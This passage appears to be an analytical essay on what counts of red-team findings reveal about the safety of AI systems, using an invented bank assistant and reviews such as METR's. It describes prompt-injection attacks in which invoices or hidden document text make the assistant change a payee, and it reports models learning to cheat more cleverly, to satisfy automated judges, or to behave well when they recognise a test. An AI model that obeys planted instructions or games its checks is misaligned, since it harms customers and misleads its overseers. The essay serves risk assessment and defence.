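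Now suppose both teams use the same collection of jailbreaks and the same attacking model. They again find 20 and 15 flaws, but 12 are in common. The estimated total falls to 25, with only 2 unseen. The assistant has not changed and the teams have found fewer distinct flaws between them, yet the bank's estimate is much more reassuring. The ecologists would have the same problem if they took both samples from one corner of the lake.

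Teams that share nothing can also find too many of the same flaws, because some flaws are easier to find than others. Suppose an assistant has 200 flaws, and each team has a 60% chance of finding each of the 30 easy ones and a 1% chance of finding each of the 170 hard ones. On average, each team finds about 20 flaws, nearly all of them easy, and the two teams have about 11 in common. The formula gives a total of about 36 flaws, with 7 unseen, but about 171 actually remain unseen.

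The formula will also overestimate the total if one team attacks only through invoices and the other only through the chat window, because they will have few findings in common. If they have none in common, the formula gives no estimate, because it requires dividing by zero.

*An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* (2023) rejects capture-recapture for fuzzing, in which a program feeds many unusual inputs to software and checks for crashes. It rejects the method because analysts often can't tell whether two crashes come from the same vulnerability, and because the two searches are not statistically independent. Both objections apply to AI red-teaming, where testers can reasonably disagree about which results to merge. If one team records a single defect in the payment tool and the other records three wrong behaviours, the overlap depends on who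 compares the lists.

Planting flaws is another way to estimate the detection probability, as *Vulnerability Forecasting* (2020) describes. The invented bank could plant ten flaws in its sealed copy without telling the testers. If they found four, the detection probability would be about 40%, and 20 genuine findings would suggest about 50 genuine flaws. But with only ten planted flaws, the true probability could plausibly be from about 12% to 74%. Planted flaws may also be easier to find than real ones, since somebody at the bank had to think of them.

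A bank with only one team can estimate what it has missed from the findings that turned up exactly once. In *STADS* (2018), the software-testing researcher Böhme treats testing as a search for new species. If many species in a sample appear only once, the sample probably missed others. Suppose an automated tool makes 1,000 attacks on the assistant and discovers 12 attack patterns that work, 5 of which appear exactly once. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next attack reveals a new pattern is 5 ÷ 1,000, or 0.5%. At that rate, finding another would take about 200 more attacks, few enough that stopping would be hard to justify. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) uses the number of species seen once in a related formula to forecast how many more a longer test would discover.

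These estimates apply only to what the tool can produce. If it never photographs an invoice, it cannot find an attack that requires a photograph, however many more tests it runs.

Another method is to fit a curve to the number of new defects found over time. A falling rate suggests few remain. According to *Predicting Defect Content*, such curves have been less accurate than capture-recapture. A falling rate may also mean the testers have run out of ideas. If the bank's red team finds nine flaws in its first week and one in its fourth, a new tester or a better attacking model could still find nine more in the fifth.

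Capture-recapture underestimates how many vulnerabilities remain when testers share tools or when some vulnerabilities are harder to find than others. A high estimate is therefore a good reason to keep testing, but a low one doesn't give firms much reason to stop.

### What zero failures establish

A red team that finds no failures can still set an upper limit on the failure rate if it sampled at random. If it tests 300 conversations drawn at random from those customers are likely to have, and none fails, the bank can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1%. The arithmetic is the same as in retesting a repair, and the upper limit is approximately 3 divided by the number of trials.

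If the bank has 100,000 conversations a day, a 1% failure rate means 1,000 failures a day. The true rate may be far lower, even zero, but the test can't establish that. To bring the upper limit down to one failure a day, the bank would need about 300,000 random trials without a failure.

The limit also applies only to conversations like those in the sample. *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* (Ryan) reports Anthropic's warning that a model which handles the first message well may respond badly by the fifth, because people often extract harmful information gradually. So 300 clean single-message tests are little evidence of how the model behaves in long conversations, however carefully the bank drew its sample.

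Attackers are a bigger problem because they don't choose conversations at random. Suppose one invoice wording in a million makes the assistant change the payee. A test of 300 random wordings will almost certainly miss it. But a fraudster who finds it, by skill or by automated search, can send it to every customer, however rare it is among random wordings.

Security researchers disagree about how much it shows when a test finds no vulnerabilities. *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain* describes a hypothetical fuzzer that runs for 300 hours without finding one, and concludes that fuzzing provides little or no evidence about what is still undiscovered. *STADS* reaches a more optimistic conclusion. It provides an upper limit on the chance that an error remains undiscovered, even if the test has found none, but the limit covers only errors within the fuzzer's search space.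 The more pessimistic view is usually the better guide for a bank, since a fraudster can search outside that space.

### Forecasting failures too rare to see

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, found a way to learn more from failed attacks. A question that a model refuses once may still have a small chance of producing a harmful answer if someone repeats it. The researchers, most of whom work at Anthropic, measured this chance for each question in a small test. They then used the most dangerous questions to forecast how dangerous the worst question in a much larger set would be.

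The forecast relies on a regular pattern among the highest failure probabilities. As an invented example, suppose the bank tests 1,000 malicious invoices. Each of the worst 1% has at least a 1 in 10,000 chance of changing the payee, and the worst has a 1 in 1,000 chance. If the bank tried each invoice once, it would probably see no failures.

Written as powers of ten, these chances are 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻³. In the researchers' model, the size of the exponent shrinks by the same proportion each time the number of invoices grows tenfold. Here it fell by a quarter, from 4 to 3, so it should fall to 2.25 for the worst of 10,000 invoices and to about 1.7 for the worst of 100,000. The worst of 100,000 invoices is therefore forecast to work about 2% of the time. This example uses only two points, whereas Jones and colleagues fitted a line to the ten highest values in each test.

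The researchers tested the method on requests for instructions to make 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological substances. A model without the usual safety training wrote 100,000 questions about each. When the researchers used 900 questions to forecast the risk from 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all settings, some of which used only 100 test questions, 72% of the forecasts of the worst question were that close.

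If a forecast with a factor-of-ten margin says that an attack works 2% of the time, the bank may have to plan for anything from 0.2% to 20%, and sometimes the true value will lie outside even that range. The forecasts of the worst question were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method. Jones and colleagues worry most about underestimates because they give developers a false sense of security.

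The method assumes that the test questions resemble the ones people will ask after launch, and that attackers don't adapt. It therefore covers a fraudster who sends many similar invoices but not one who studies the assistant and invents a new kind of attack. Most of the experiments measured the probability that the model would produce a particular harmful sentence or keyword, because this took much less computation than generating many full answers. A bank that buys its model may be unable to obtain those probabilities, in which case it would have to repeat each attack thousands of times.

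Even so, the method would be useful for the invented bank's invoice tests, because it could show that many attacks had nearly succeeded even when none did. A low forecast would be less informative, because it would cover only attacks similar to those tested.

### Whether repairs hold against new attacks

The board's count of two open findings is also correct only if all nine repairs hold. Suppose each repair has an 80% chance of holding against new variations of the attack, independently of the others. On average, about two of the nine will fail, and the chance that all nine hold is only 13%. About four of the eleven flaws would then be open, and the board would not know which repairs had failed.

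That 80% can't be assumed to be typical, because the evidence on how well repairs generalise is mixed and mostly indirect. Most of the defences Nasr and colleagues tested failed against adaptive attackers, but the refusals Microsoft's models learned in English carried over to three other languages.

Training can also teach a model to avoid detection. Christiano (2026), a former head of safety at the US government's main AI agency, argues in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* that models penalised for cheating sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly instead of stopping. He is discussing models that cheat to get higher scores in training, but a bank could create a similar problem if it retrained its assistant on every answer that an automated judge marked as harmful. The assistant might learn to give the same advice in words that the judge accepts. People would then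 have to read a sample of the answers to find out what had changed.

How well a repair protects against untested attacks depends on how it works. If the payment tool checks every payee against the customer's own choice in the bank's records, the wording of a fraudster's invoice doesn't matter. That repair should stop even attacks nobody has thought of, provided they have to go through the check. A filter gives no such assurance about new wordings. If the developers instead train the model further, they have even less basis for predicting which attacks will fail, so they have to test.

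A correct fix can expose other flaws. *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect* (2026) explains that some defects are unreachable until developers remove another one. Suppose the assistant can't open documents longer than ten pages. Once the developers fix this, a customer can upload a 40-page contract with a hidden instruction on the last page. The fix reduces the number of open findings by one but gives attackers a new route to the payment form.

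Repairs can also introduce new flaws. According to *Vulnerability Forecasting*, a team that changes its code too quickly may add vulnerabilities faster than its fixes remove them. The invented bank's developers face this danger a week before launch, when they are trying to close their last findings.

### When a failure to break the system is good evidence

Defenders of red-teaming can reasonably object that if skilled testers with plenty of time and full access fail to steal a customer's money, the bank has more evidence that its system is safe than if nobody had tried.

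A bank learns more from a red team finding nothing if the team was likely to find any serious flaw that existed. Suppose that before the exercise, the bank thinks there is a 50% chance that its AI assistant has a serious payment flaw, and the red team then finds none. If the team would have found such a flaw 80% of the time, the chance that one exists falls to about 17%. If the team would have found it only 10% of the time, the chance falls only to about 47%.

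The bank can't know the detection probability exactly, but it can ask for evidence about it. If a team fails to break an assistant after six weeks with access to the logs and instructions, that is reassuring if the team quickly broke nine of the last ten similar assistants, but not if it has never broken anything. The result also applies only to attackers who are no better than the testers. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol's failures against the UK AI Security Institute's hardest network did not show what newer models could do.

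The defenders can also point out that a count of findings is a minimum. If the red team correctly confirmed eleven separate flaws, the assistant had at least eleven. A count can therefore justify stopping a launch, because one confirmed way to steal customers' money may be enough to refuse it, but a low count can't show that the assistant has few flaws.

Bullwinkel and colleagues wrote partly in answer to what they call "a healthy dose of skepticism about the efficacy of current AI red teaming efforts". Their case studies from Microsoft show that red teams find dangerous flaws in real products, but can't show what share of the flaws the teams found, since nobody has a complete list.

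### "Security theater" and METR's review of Anthropic

Much of that scepticism goes back to *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024), in which Feffer, Sinha and colleagues examined recent industry exercises and surveyed the research. They concluded that presenting red-teaming as a cure for every risk comes close to "security theater", measures that make people feel safer without doing much to protect them. But they thought that companies might be using red-teaming effectively in private, together with other methods, and they offered a bank of questions to guide future exercises.

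*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) partly agrees. It calls red-teaming "definitely a part" of the solution, but only a small part of the set of tools developers should use. It also criticises current efforts for focusing too narrowly on technical flaws in models. Microsoft's practice of testing whole products addresses some of that criticism, but few findings from such tests still wouldn't show that a system is safe.

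The criticism by Feffer and colleagues is nearly three years old, and testers now have better tools. It still applies to a bank that tells its board "two findings open" without mentioning what the team attacked, for how long or with what chance of success. It applies much less if the team found a way to steal money and the bank redesigned its payment tool in response, because customers are then safer even if nobody knows how many flaws remain.

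METR's work in 2026 shows how an outside reviewer can separate a conclusion about safety from the evidence offered for it. In August, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models, meaning models that pursue aims their developers did not intend, as low. It argued separately about misalignment Anthropic knew of and misalignment it might have missed. This is better than a count of open findings, which covers only known problems. The report lists as one limitation that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes. A model that recognises a test might behave better than in normal use, so a clean result could be misleading even after thorough testing.

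Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed with Anthropic's low risk rating as their best guess, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training had proved reliable. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. A low result is weak evidence of low risk if the method would give much the same result when the risk was high.

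The review has weaknesses. METR describes it as relatively lightweight, and it relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could also have vetoed publication, though it made no redactions and Jurkovic and colleagues did not change their conclusions. The internal version included examples missing from the public one, which led the reviewers to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A bank's directors could similarly get too favourable a picture if they see only a summary of the red team's findings.

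METR made a similar distinction when it assessed another risk, that AI could dangerously speed up research and development. In May, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its claim that this risk was very low. In November, after getting access to extensive non-public data, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July had been low. It also thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

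The invented bank could reason as Jurkovic and colleagues do, and base part of its case on what the assistant can't do. Suppose the payment system, which the assistant can't change, limits every payment the assistant prepares to €200 and accepts only payees the customer has paid before. A flaw the red team missed could still cause trouble, but using it to empty an account would be much harder. The bank would then need good evidence that those two limits work, which is far less to test than every message a fraudster might write.

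## What counts are good for and how to report them

The invented bank can use even a short list of findings to prove that a kind of failure exists, show developers what to repair, compare two versions of its assistant, show that its testing programme is active, and choose the next test. Each use depends on a condition that the count alone doesn't include. The list can't show that the assistant is safe.

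### Uses that hold, and what each one needs

One finding is enough to prove that a failure is possible. If a tester gets the assistant to quote another customer's bank statement, the bank can no longer claim that the document index keeps customers' documents separate, and forty more examples would add little. But someone else must be able to reproduce the result, or the developers may argue, perhaps correctly, that the fault was in the test copy.

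A register also works as a repair list if each entry is a fixable defect with a named owner. The age of an entry can matter more than the number of entries. 서 and 박 (2026), in *[단독] 'AI 해킹, 발등의 불인데' 은행 매년 취약점 1000건 발생..일부 3년째 '방치'*, describe two flaws that a Korean bank discovered in 2024 and still had not repaired in August 2026. A repair would have meant stopping or replacing a whole system, so the bank relies on temporary protections such as blocking rules and closer monitoring. If its directors saw only a count of two open findings, they would not learn how old the flaws were, why they remained or what protections were in place.

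Repair speed is a common alternative to a count. Moody's Ratings' *Arms Race* (2026) compares sectors by the median number of days they take to repair vulnerabilities, and financial institutions are faster than most. But a median can hide the worst cases. If the invented bank repairs nine findings in ten days each and never repairs the other two, the median is ten days, whether or not the bank includes those two. The bank should also report the age of its oldest open finding.

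To compare an old version of the assistant with a new one, the bank needs to test both with the same attacks, number of attempts, judges and settings. The judges used by Dimino and colleagues read any reasoning a model displayed before its answer, as well as the answer itself, so a new version that hides its reasoning could score better without being any safer. The researchers also found that attacks succeed more often when a model's answers are more random, so changing the randomness setting between tests makes the comparison invalid.

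The bank also needs enough attempts to distinguish a real change from chance. Suppose an attack works in 20 of 400 attempts on the old version and 12 of 400 on the new one, a fall from 5% to 3%. If the attempts are independent and the versions are equally vulnerable, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large, in either direction, about 15% of the time. With 4,000 attempts on each version, the same percentages would be convincing evidence of a real difference.

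Numbers of tests, hours and staff show that a programme is active. In South Korea, the Financial Supervisory Service doubled the number of firms in its surprise hacking exercise from 20 to 40 in 2026 (박, 2026, *이찬진 금감원장 “보안사고 시 CEO가 현장서 직접 확인해야*). The Financial Security Institute, which monitors and tests the country's financial firms, planned to expand its AI staff from 9 to 20 and create a dedicated AI red team (ZDNet Korea, 2026, *금융AI 신뢰·안전성 평가 프레임워크 올해 나온다*). These figures are useful measures of effort, because a programme has to do some testing to find vulnerabilities.

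Security activity doesn't guarantee protection, though. On 17 September 2026, the institute held a seminar on how an AI agent had attacked a Korean financial firm and how others could defend themselves. About 160 people attended, including staff from KB Kookmin Bank, Hana Bank, Hyundai Capital and Welcome Savings Bank. *AI 해킹 수법·대응책까지 공유했는데… 2주 뒤 금융권 줄줄이 정보유출* (김, 2026) reports that all four firms suffered data breaches about two weeks later. The seminar's advice may not have closely fitted these attacks, which targeted systems the firms ran themselves, whereas the seminar's example involved an outside vendor's unpatched software. The institute had also warned that one or two checks a year would not catch such attacks.

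Findings can guide the next test if the team records how long it spent on each part of the system. Suppose the invented bank's testers found two flaws in 150 hours on the chat window and five in 20 hours on uploaded invoices. That is one flaw every 75 hours for the chat window and one every four hours for invoices, so the next exercise should probably start with invoices. If they spent no time on the page where contractors edit product documents, the lack of findings there doesn't show that the page is secure. The attackers in Korea looked for neglected places like this. The Korea Times' *AI-powered attacks on banks expose technological lag in Korea's financial cyber defenses* (2026) reports that they avoided the banks' core networks and repeatedly probed less-protected systems used by employees, contractors and loan agents.

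### What financial firms and supervisors have published

Published counts of the flaws that financial firms discovered in their AI systems before launch are hard to find. Commonwealth Bank gives none. Lakara and colleagues write that JPMorganChase's Fence framework identifies and tests vulnerabilities separately for each use of AI. The bank may well have a count for each use, but they don't publish one. The Bloomberg team's figure of 772 unsafe outputs, described earlier, is a count of answers, not flaws.

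The Korean supervisor has disclosed a little more. Its 2024 exercises covered six banks in the first half of the year and 12 other companies in the second, and included attacks on generative AI. The Asia Business Daily's *Financial Sector Conducts Cyber Simulation Training with White Hackers* reports a "good" rating and describes two conventional flaws. One company's web server accepted unauthorised file uploads, and another company handled a flood of traffic badly. The article doesn't give the total number of flaws, the hours of testing or the number of AI systems.

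The 2026 exercise was the first to include what the FSS called AI red-teaming. According to The Asia Business Daily's *FSS Expands Blind Penetration Testing for Financial Sector to Twice a Year*, testers would try to make generative AI services leak information or respond abnormally. The FSS planned to have firms fix any flaws immediately and to share common flaws with the rest of the sector. This is a sensible use of findings, and it does not require counting them. The announcement came before the tests, so it contains no results. The exercise also covers services that customers already use, not systems awaiting launch.

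None of these disclosures gives a count of AI flaws that a reader could interpret. Better figures may exist elsewhere, and the Financial Security Institute could soon publish some. It has drawn up an evaluation scheme with ten criteria, covering problems such as invented answers, bias and security threats, and plans to start using it formally in 2027 after a pilot (The Asia Business Daily's *Financial Security Institute Develops Financial AI Safety Evaluation System* (2026)).

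Much better figures exist for penetration tests of ordinary bank technology. The FSS gave a member of parliament yearly totals for 20 Korean banks, which 서 and 박 published. The number of vulnerabilities per test is calculated from them:

| Year | Tests | Valid vulnerabilities | Vulnerabilities per test | Still open in August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 93 | 683 | 7.3 | 0 |
| 2023 | 82 | 785 | 9.6 | 0 |
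| 2024 | 107 | 1,071 | 10.0 | 2 |
| 2025 | 121 | 1,286 | 10.6 | 1 |
| 2026, to August | 78 | 952 | 12.2 | 106 |

By August 2026, the 20 banks had repaired all but three of the 3,825 vulnerabilities they found from 2022 to 2025. Attackers still stole data from Shinhan Bank, KB Kookmin Bank and Hana Bank, presumably among the 20, about a month later. They may have used flaws that no tester had found, or some of the 106 still open from 2026, but we can't tell from the totals.

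The rise from 7.3 to 12.2 vulnerabilities per test is just as hard to interpret. 박 and 서 (2026), in *[단독] "AI 해킹은 날뛰는데"..은행 모의해킹, 90%가 '구식'..사실상 속수무책*, report that Korean banks first used AI agents in penetration tests in 2026. AI tools may have helped testers find more that year, but if the report is right, they can't explain the earlier increase. The tests may also have become longer, the testers more skilled or the software worse. The table doesn't give the hours, the severity grades or the rule for calling a vulnerability "valid", which a reader would need to choose between these explanations.

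A worldwide total has the same weakness. Financial News (2026) reports that NIST disclosed 35,872 new software vulnerabilities in the first half of 2026, up 51.6% from a year earlier. As at Bank of America, better searching probably explains more of the increase than worse software does.

After the October breaches, Korean regulators reported security deficiencies at 130 of the 555 firms they had reviewed by 8 October, or 23% (Park, 2026, *AI-driven cyberattacks hit 16 financial firms, expose 100,000 records*). Because the regulators included the number of firms reviewed, readers can tell how common deficiencies were, but the figure counts a missing update the same as a flaw that gives access to customers' loan records.

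### One quarterly report, three true stories

In this example, the invented bank's red team sends the board two quarters of results, covering all the AI systems it tested before launch:

| Measure | Last quarter | This quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Findings | 14 | 37 |
| Systems tested | 6 | 20 |
| Tester hours | 400 | 1,600 |
| Findings per system | 2.3 | 1.9 |
| Findings per 100 hours | 3.5 | 2.3 |
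| High-severity findings accepted at launch | 0 | 3 |

The head of security tells the board that the programme is working better than ever, because it tested more than three times as many systems and found more than two and a half times as many flaws. The head of technology says the bank's AI systems are improving, since findings per system fell by about a fifth and findings per hour by about a third. The head of risk says the bank is more exposed, because it opened systems to users despite knowing of three serious flaws in them.

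All three have quoted the table correctly, but the head of technology's conclusion is the weakest. Testers spent 80 hours on each system, up from 67, so a shorter search doesn't explain the lower average, but the choice of systems could. For example, if the original six systems were tested again and had 18 findings, while 14 simple staff tools had 19 between them, the original systems would have gone from 2.3 findings each to 3.0. The bank-wide average would still have fallen to 1.9, because the staff tools had only 1.4 each.

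The last row bears most directly on risk because it describes dangers that users now face. But a rise from zero to three doesn't prove that the bank has lowered its standards. If each system had the same 15% chance of launching with a serious flaw, the bank would expect three such launches among 20 systems and would have a 38% chance of none among six. The directors would learn more from reading the three findings. One could let a fraudster empty an account, while another might be harmless as long as the payment system rejects large transfers. The directors should ask what each flaw allows, how much it could cost, and why the person who accepted it thought the launch could not wait.

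### When a count becomes a target

People judged by a number have a reason to improve it, and there are usually easier ways to do that than making the system safer. It's easy to identify opportunities for AI red teams to do this, but harder to say how often they take them.

A red team that has to justify its budget by its number of findings can raise that number by splitting them. In the exercise with 48 successful conversations and two root causes, a team with a yearly target of 40 findings could meet it in that exercise alone by counting each conversation as a finding. Bug bounty programmes, which pay outsiders for the flaws they report, have long faced this problem. They usually pay only the first person to report each valid flaw, and pay more for severe ones. This removes the reward for duplicates, but gives people a reason to report one flaw as several and to argue for higher severity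 ratings.

Developers who want to pass the release gate have the opposite incentive. They can argue that five findings should count as one, or that a high finding should be medium. The AIVSS discount for strong protections makes it easy to argue for the lower severity.

Grading flaws one at a time can also hide a serious attack. When large US banks used Anthropic's Mythos model on their software, the model could link several flaws rated low to moderate into something more dangerous, according to East & Partners' *US banks accelerate cybersecurity upgrades following AI vulnerability findings* (2026). The invented assistant could have three medium findings: it follows instructions written in invoices, its approval screen shows the payee's name as the model wrote it, and its payment tool doesn't check account details. Together these flaws would let a fraudster steal money, but a gate that blocks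 launch only for high findings would let the assistant launch with all three.

Two other targets are easy to meet without reducing risk. If the bank sets a target for the share of systems tested, the team can test the staff tools first and leave the payment assistant until next year. If it sets a target for the share of findings repaired, the team can raise that share by finding and fixing trivial faults. An assistant with nine of eleven findings repaired scores 82%. If testers find another 89 spelling mistakes and developers correct them all, the score rises to 98% even though the same two findings remain open.

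The bank can make these tricks harder:

- The risk function, not the red team or the developers, chooses which systems to test.
- The red team keeps the raw conversations, so that an auditor can repeat the count.
- The report lists every finding that someone merged, downgraded or declared invalid after testing began, with the reason and the person's name.
- The people who grade serious findings don't work on the product, and they also grade any combination of findings that works as an attack in its own right.
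- Nobody's bonus depends on the number of findings, in either direction.

Of these, the list of changed findings probably offers the most for the least work. A director who sees that four findings went from high to medium in the week before launch will know what to ask. The bonus rule is the hardest to keep, because managers can reward a convenient number without writing it into anyone's contract.

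### What a useful report contains

A board report on one system can fit on a page. This version covers the eleven findings in the invented assistant, with details added for the example:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Scope | Chat, uploaded documents, payment tool and staff summaries, in a sealed copy |
| Exclusions | The supplier's own service, the real payment network, and all languages except English |
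| Version tested | The model, instructions and settings frozen on 3 February, with guardrails on |
| Access | Testers could read the instructions, the tool's specification and the logs |
| Effort | 240 tester hours; 200 attack patterns, 30 attempts each |
| Counting rule | One finding per root cause; a pattern counts if it works at least once |
| Severity | 2 high, 4 medium, 5 low |
| Root causes | 5 in the payment tool, 3 in the document index, 3 in the model's behaviour |
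| Repairs and retests | 9 repaired; no failures in 300 new attempts on each payment repair and 30 on each of the others |
| Still open | High: a photographed invoice can change the payee (6 of 300 attempts). Low: the assistant can be rude |
| Risks accepted | The chief operating officer accepts both, provided customers type the details of every new payee |
| Expiry | 3 August, or earlier after a listed change, an incident or a much better attack |

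The exclusions deserve as much attention as the findings. A director who reads that the team tested only in English can ask how many customers write in other languages, which "eleven found, nine fixed" would not prompt. The retest entry shows that some repairs are better supported than others, since 300 clean attempts are much stronger evidence than 30.

The report should distinguish accepted flaws from repaired ones. The chief operating officer accepted the flaw in photographed invoices, but it is still there. The launch depends on customers typing the payee's details, so if a designer later removes that step to make payments quicker, the acceptance should lapse that day. Someone, most obviously the finding's owner, has to tell the designer this.

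A bank has good reason to keep the details of open findings in such a report confidential. The FSS refused to identify the Korean bank with the two old flaws, or to describe the flaws, because this could show attackers a way in. That reason is much weaker for the number of systems tested, the hours spent, the counting rule and the spread of severity. If banks published those four things, outsiders could begin to interpret their totals without learning how to attack the banks.

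### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Engineers have long written them for dangerous installations such as nuclear plants. The author breaks the main claim into smaller claims that would together make it true, and attaches evidence to each. Unlike a red-team report, which describes what testers tried and found, a safety case has to include reasons why the system would be acceptable even if the testers missed something.

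Suppose the bank makes this claim about the assistant: until 3 August, a fraudster who sends malicious invoices to retail customers will not be able to steal more than €50,000 before the bank stops the attack. It rests on three smaller claims (all figures invented):

- The payment system rejects any payment above €200 that the assistant has prepared.
- It lets no payee receive more than ten such payments an hour.
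- Staff notice the attack and switch off the payment tool within 25 hours.

Ten payments of €200 make €2,000 an hour, or €50,000 over 25 hours. This calculation doesn't assume that the model resists prompt injection, so it holds even if every invoice attack works. FS-ISAC's *Preparing the Enterprise for AI-Enabled Vulnerability Discovery* (2026), advice from a security body for the financial sector, likewise recommends that firms plan containment in advance, so that a successful attack does limited damage before the response team has fully assembled.

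The claim about detection needs evidence from monitoring, and recent breaches at Korean banks are a reason for caution. Shinhan Bank took 15 hours and 26 minutes to detect its breach, Hana Bank 41 hours and 44 minutes, and KB Kookmin Bank 67 hours and 41 minutes, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *From banks to lenders, suspected AI hacks expose cracks*. At €2,000 an hour, those delays would cost about €31,000, €83,000 and €135,000, so only the shortest would keep the invented bank within its limit. The comparison isn't exact, because those attackers stole data, and customers might notice missing money sooner. Faster detection also doesn't guarantee a smaller breach. Shinhan was the quickest but lost the records of 25,727 customers, compared with 119 at Kookmin and 89 at Hana.

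Red-teamers can help most by attacking the argument as well as the software. A tester who reads this safety case might ask what happens if the fraudster has 20 accounts. Each can receive €2,000 an hour, so the total is €40,000 an hour and the attack passes €50,000 after 75 minutes. The case fails even though every component has worked as designed. The bank could then cap the total that all customers' assistants may send to recently opened accounts, and the testers would try to get round that cap. If they can't, the case becomes stronger, to the extent that they had a good chance of succeeding.

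A safety case can go wrong because its author usually wants the launch to go ahead, and a neat argument may persuade a committee that hasn't asked what is missing. Someone outside the project should therefore review the case to look for false assumptions, as METR did with Anthropic's risk report.

Incidents after launch provide evidence that no test could. Commonwealth Bank requires staff to record and assess every incident involving an AI system, analyse its root cause, and make named people responsible for managing it. The invented bank could also check each incident against the safety case to see which claim failed and whether the red team had tested that claim. If most incidents come through routes that the scope excluded, the next scope should include those routes.

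A few months without reported incidents are weaker evidence, since incidents that nobody notices go unrecorded. Korea JoongAng Daily reports that the slow detection in October raised fears that other firms had undiscovered breaches. The invented bank could estimate what share of attacks it misses by sending itself harmless fake attacks in the live app, between accounts it owns, without warning the staff on duty. If they catch only three out of ten, a month without reported incidents should not reassure anyone.
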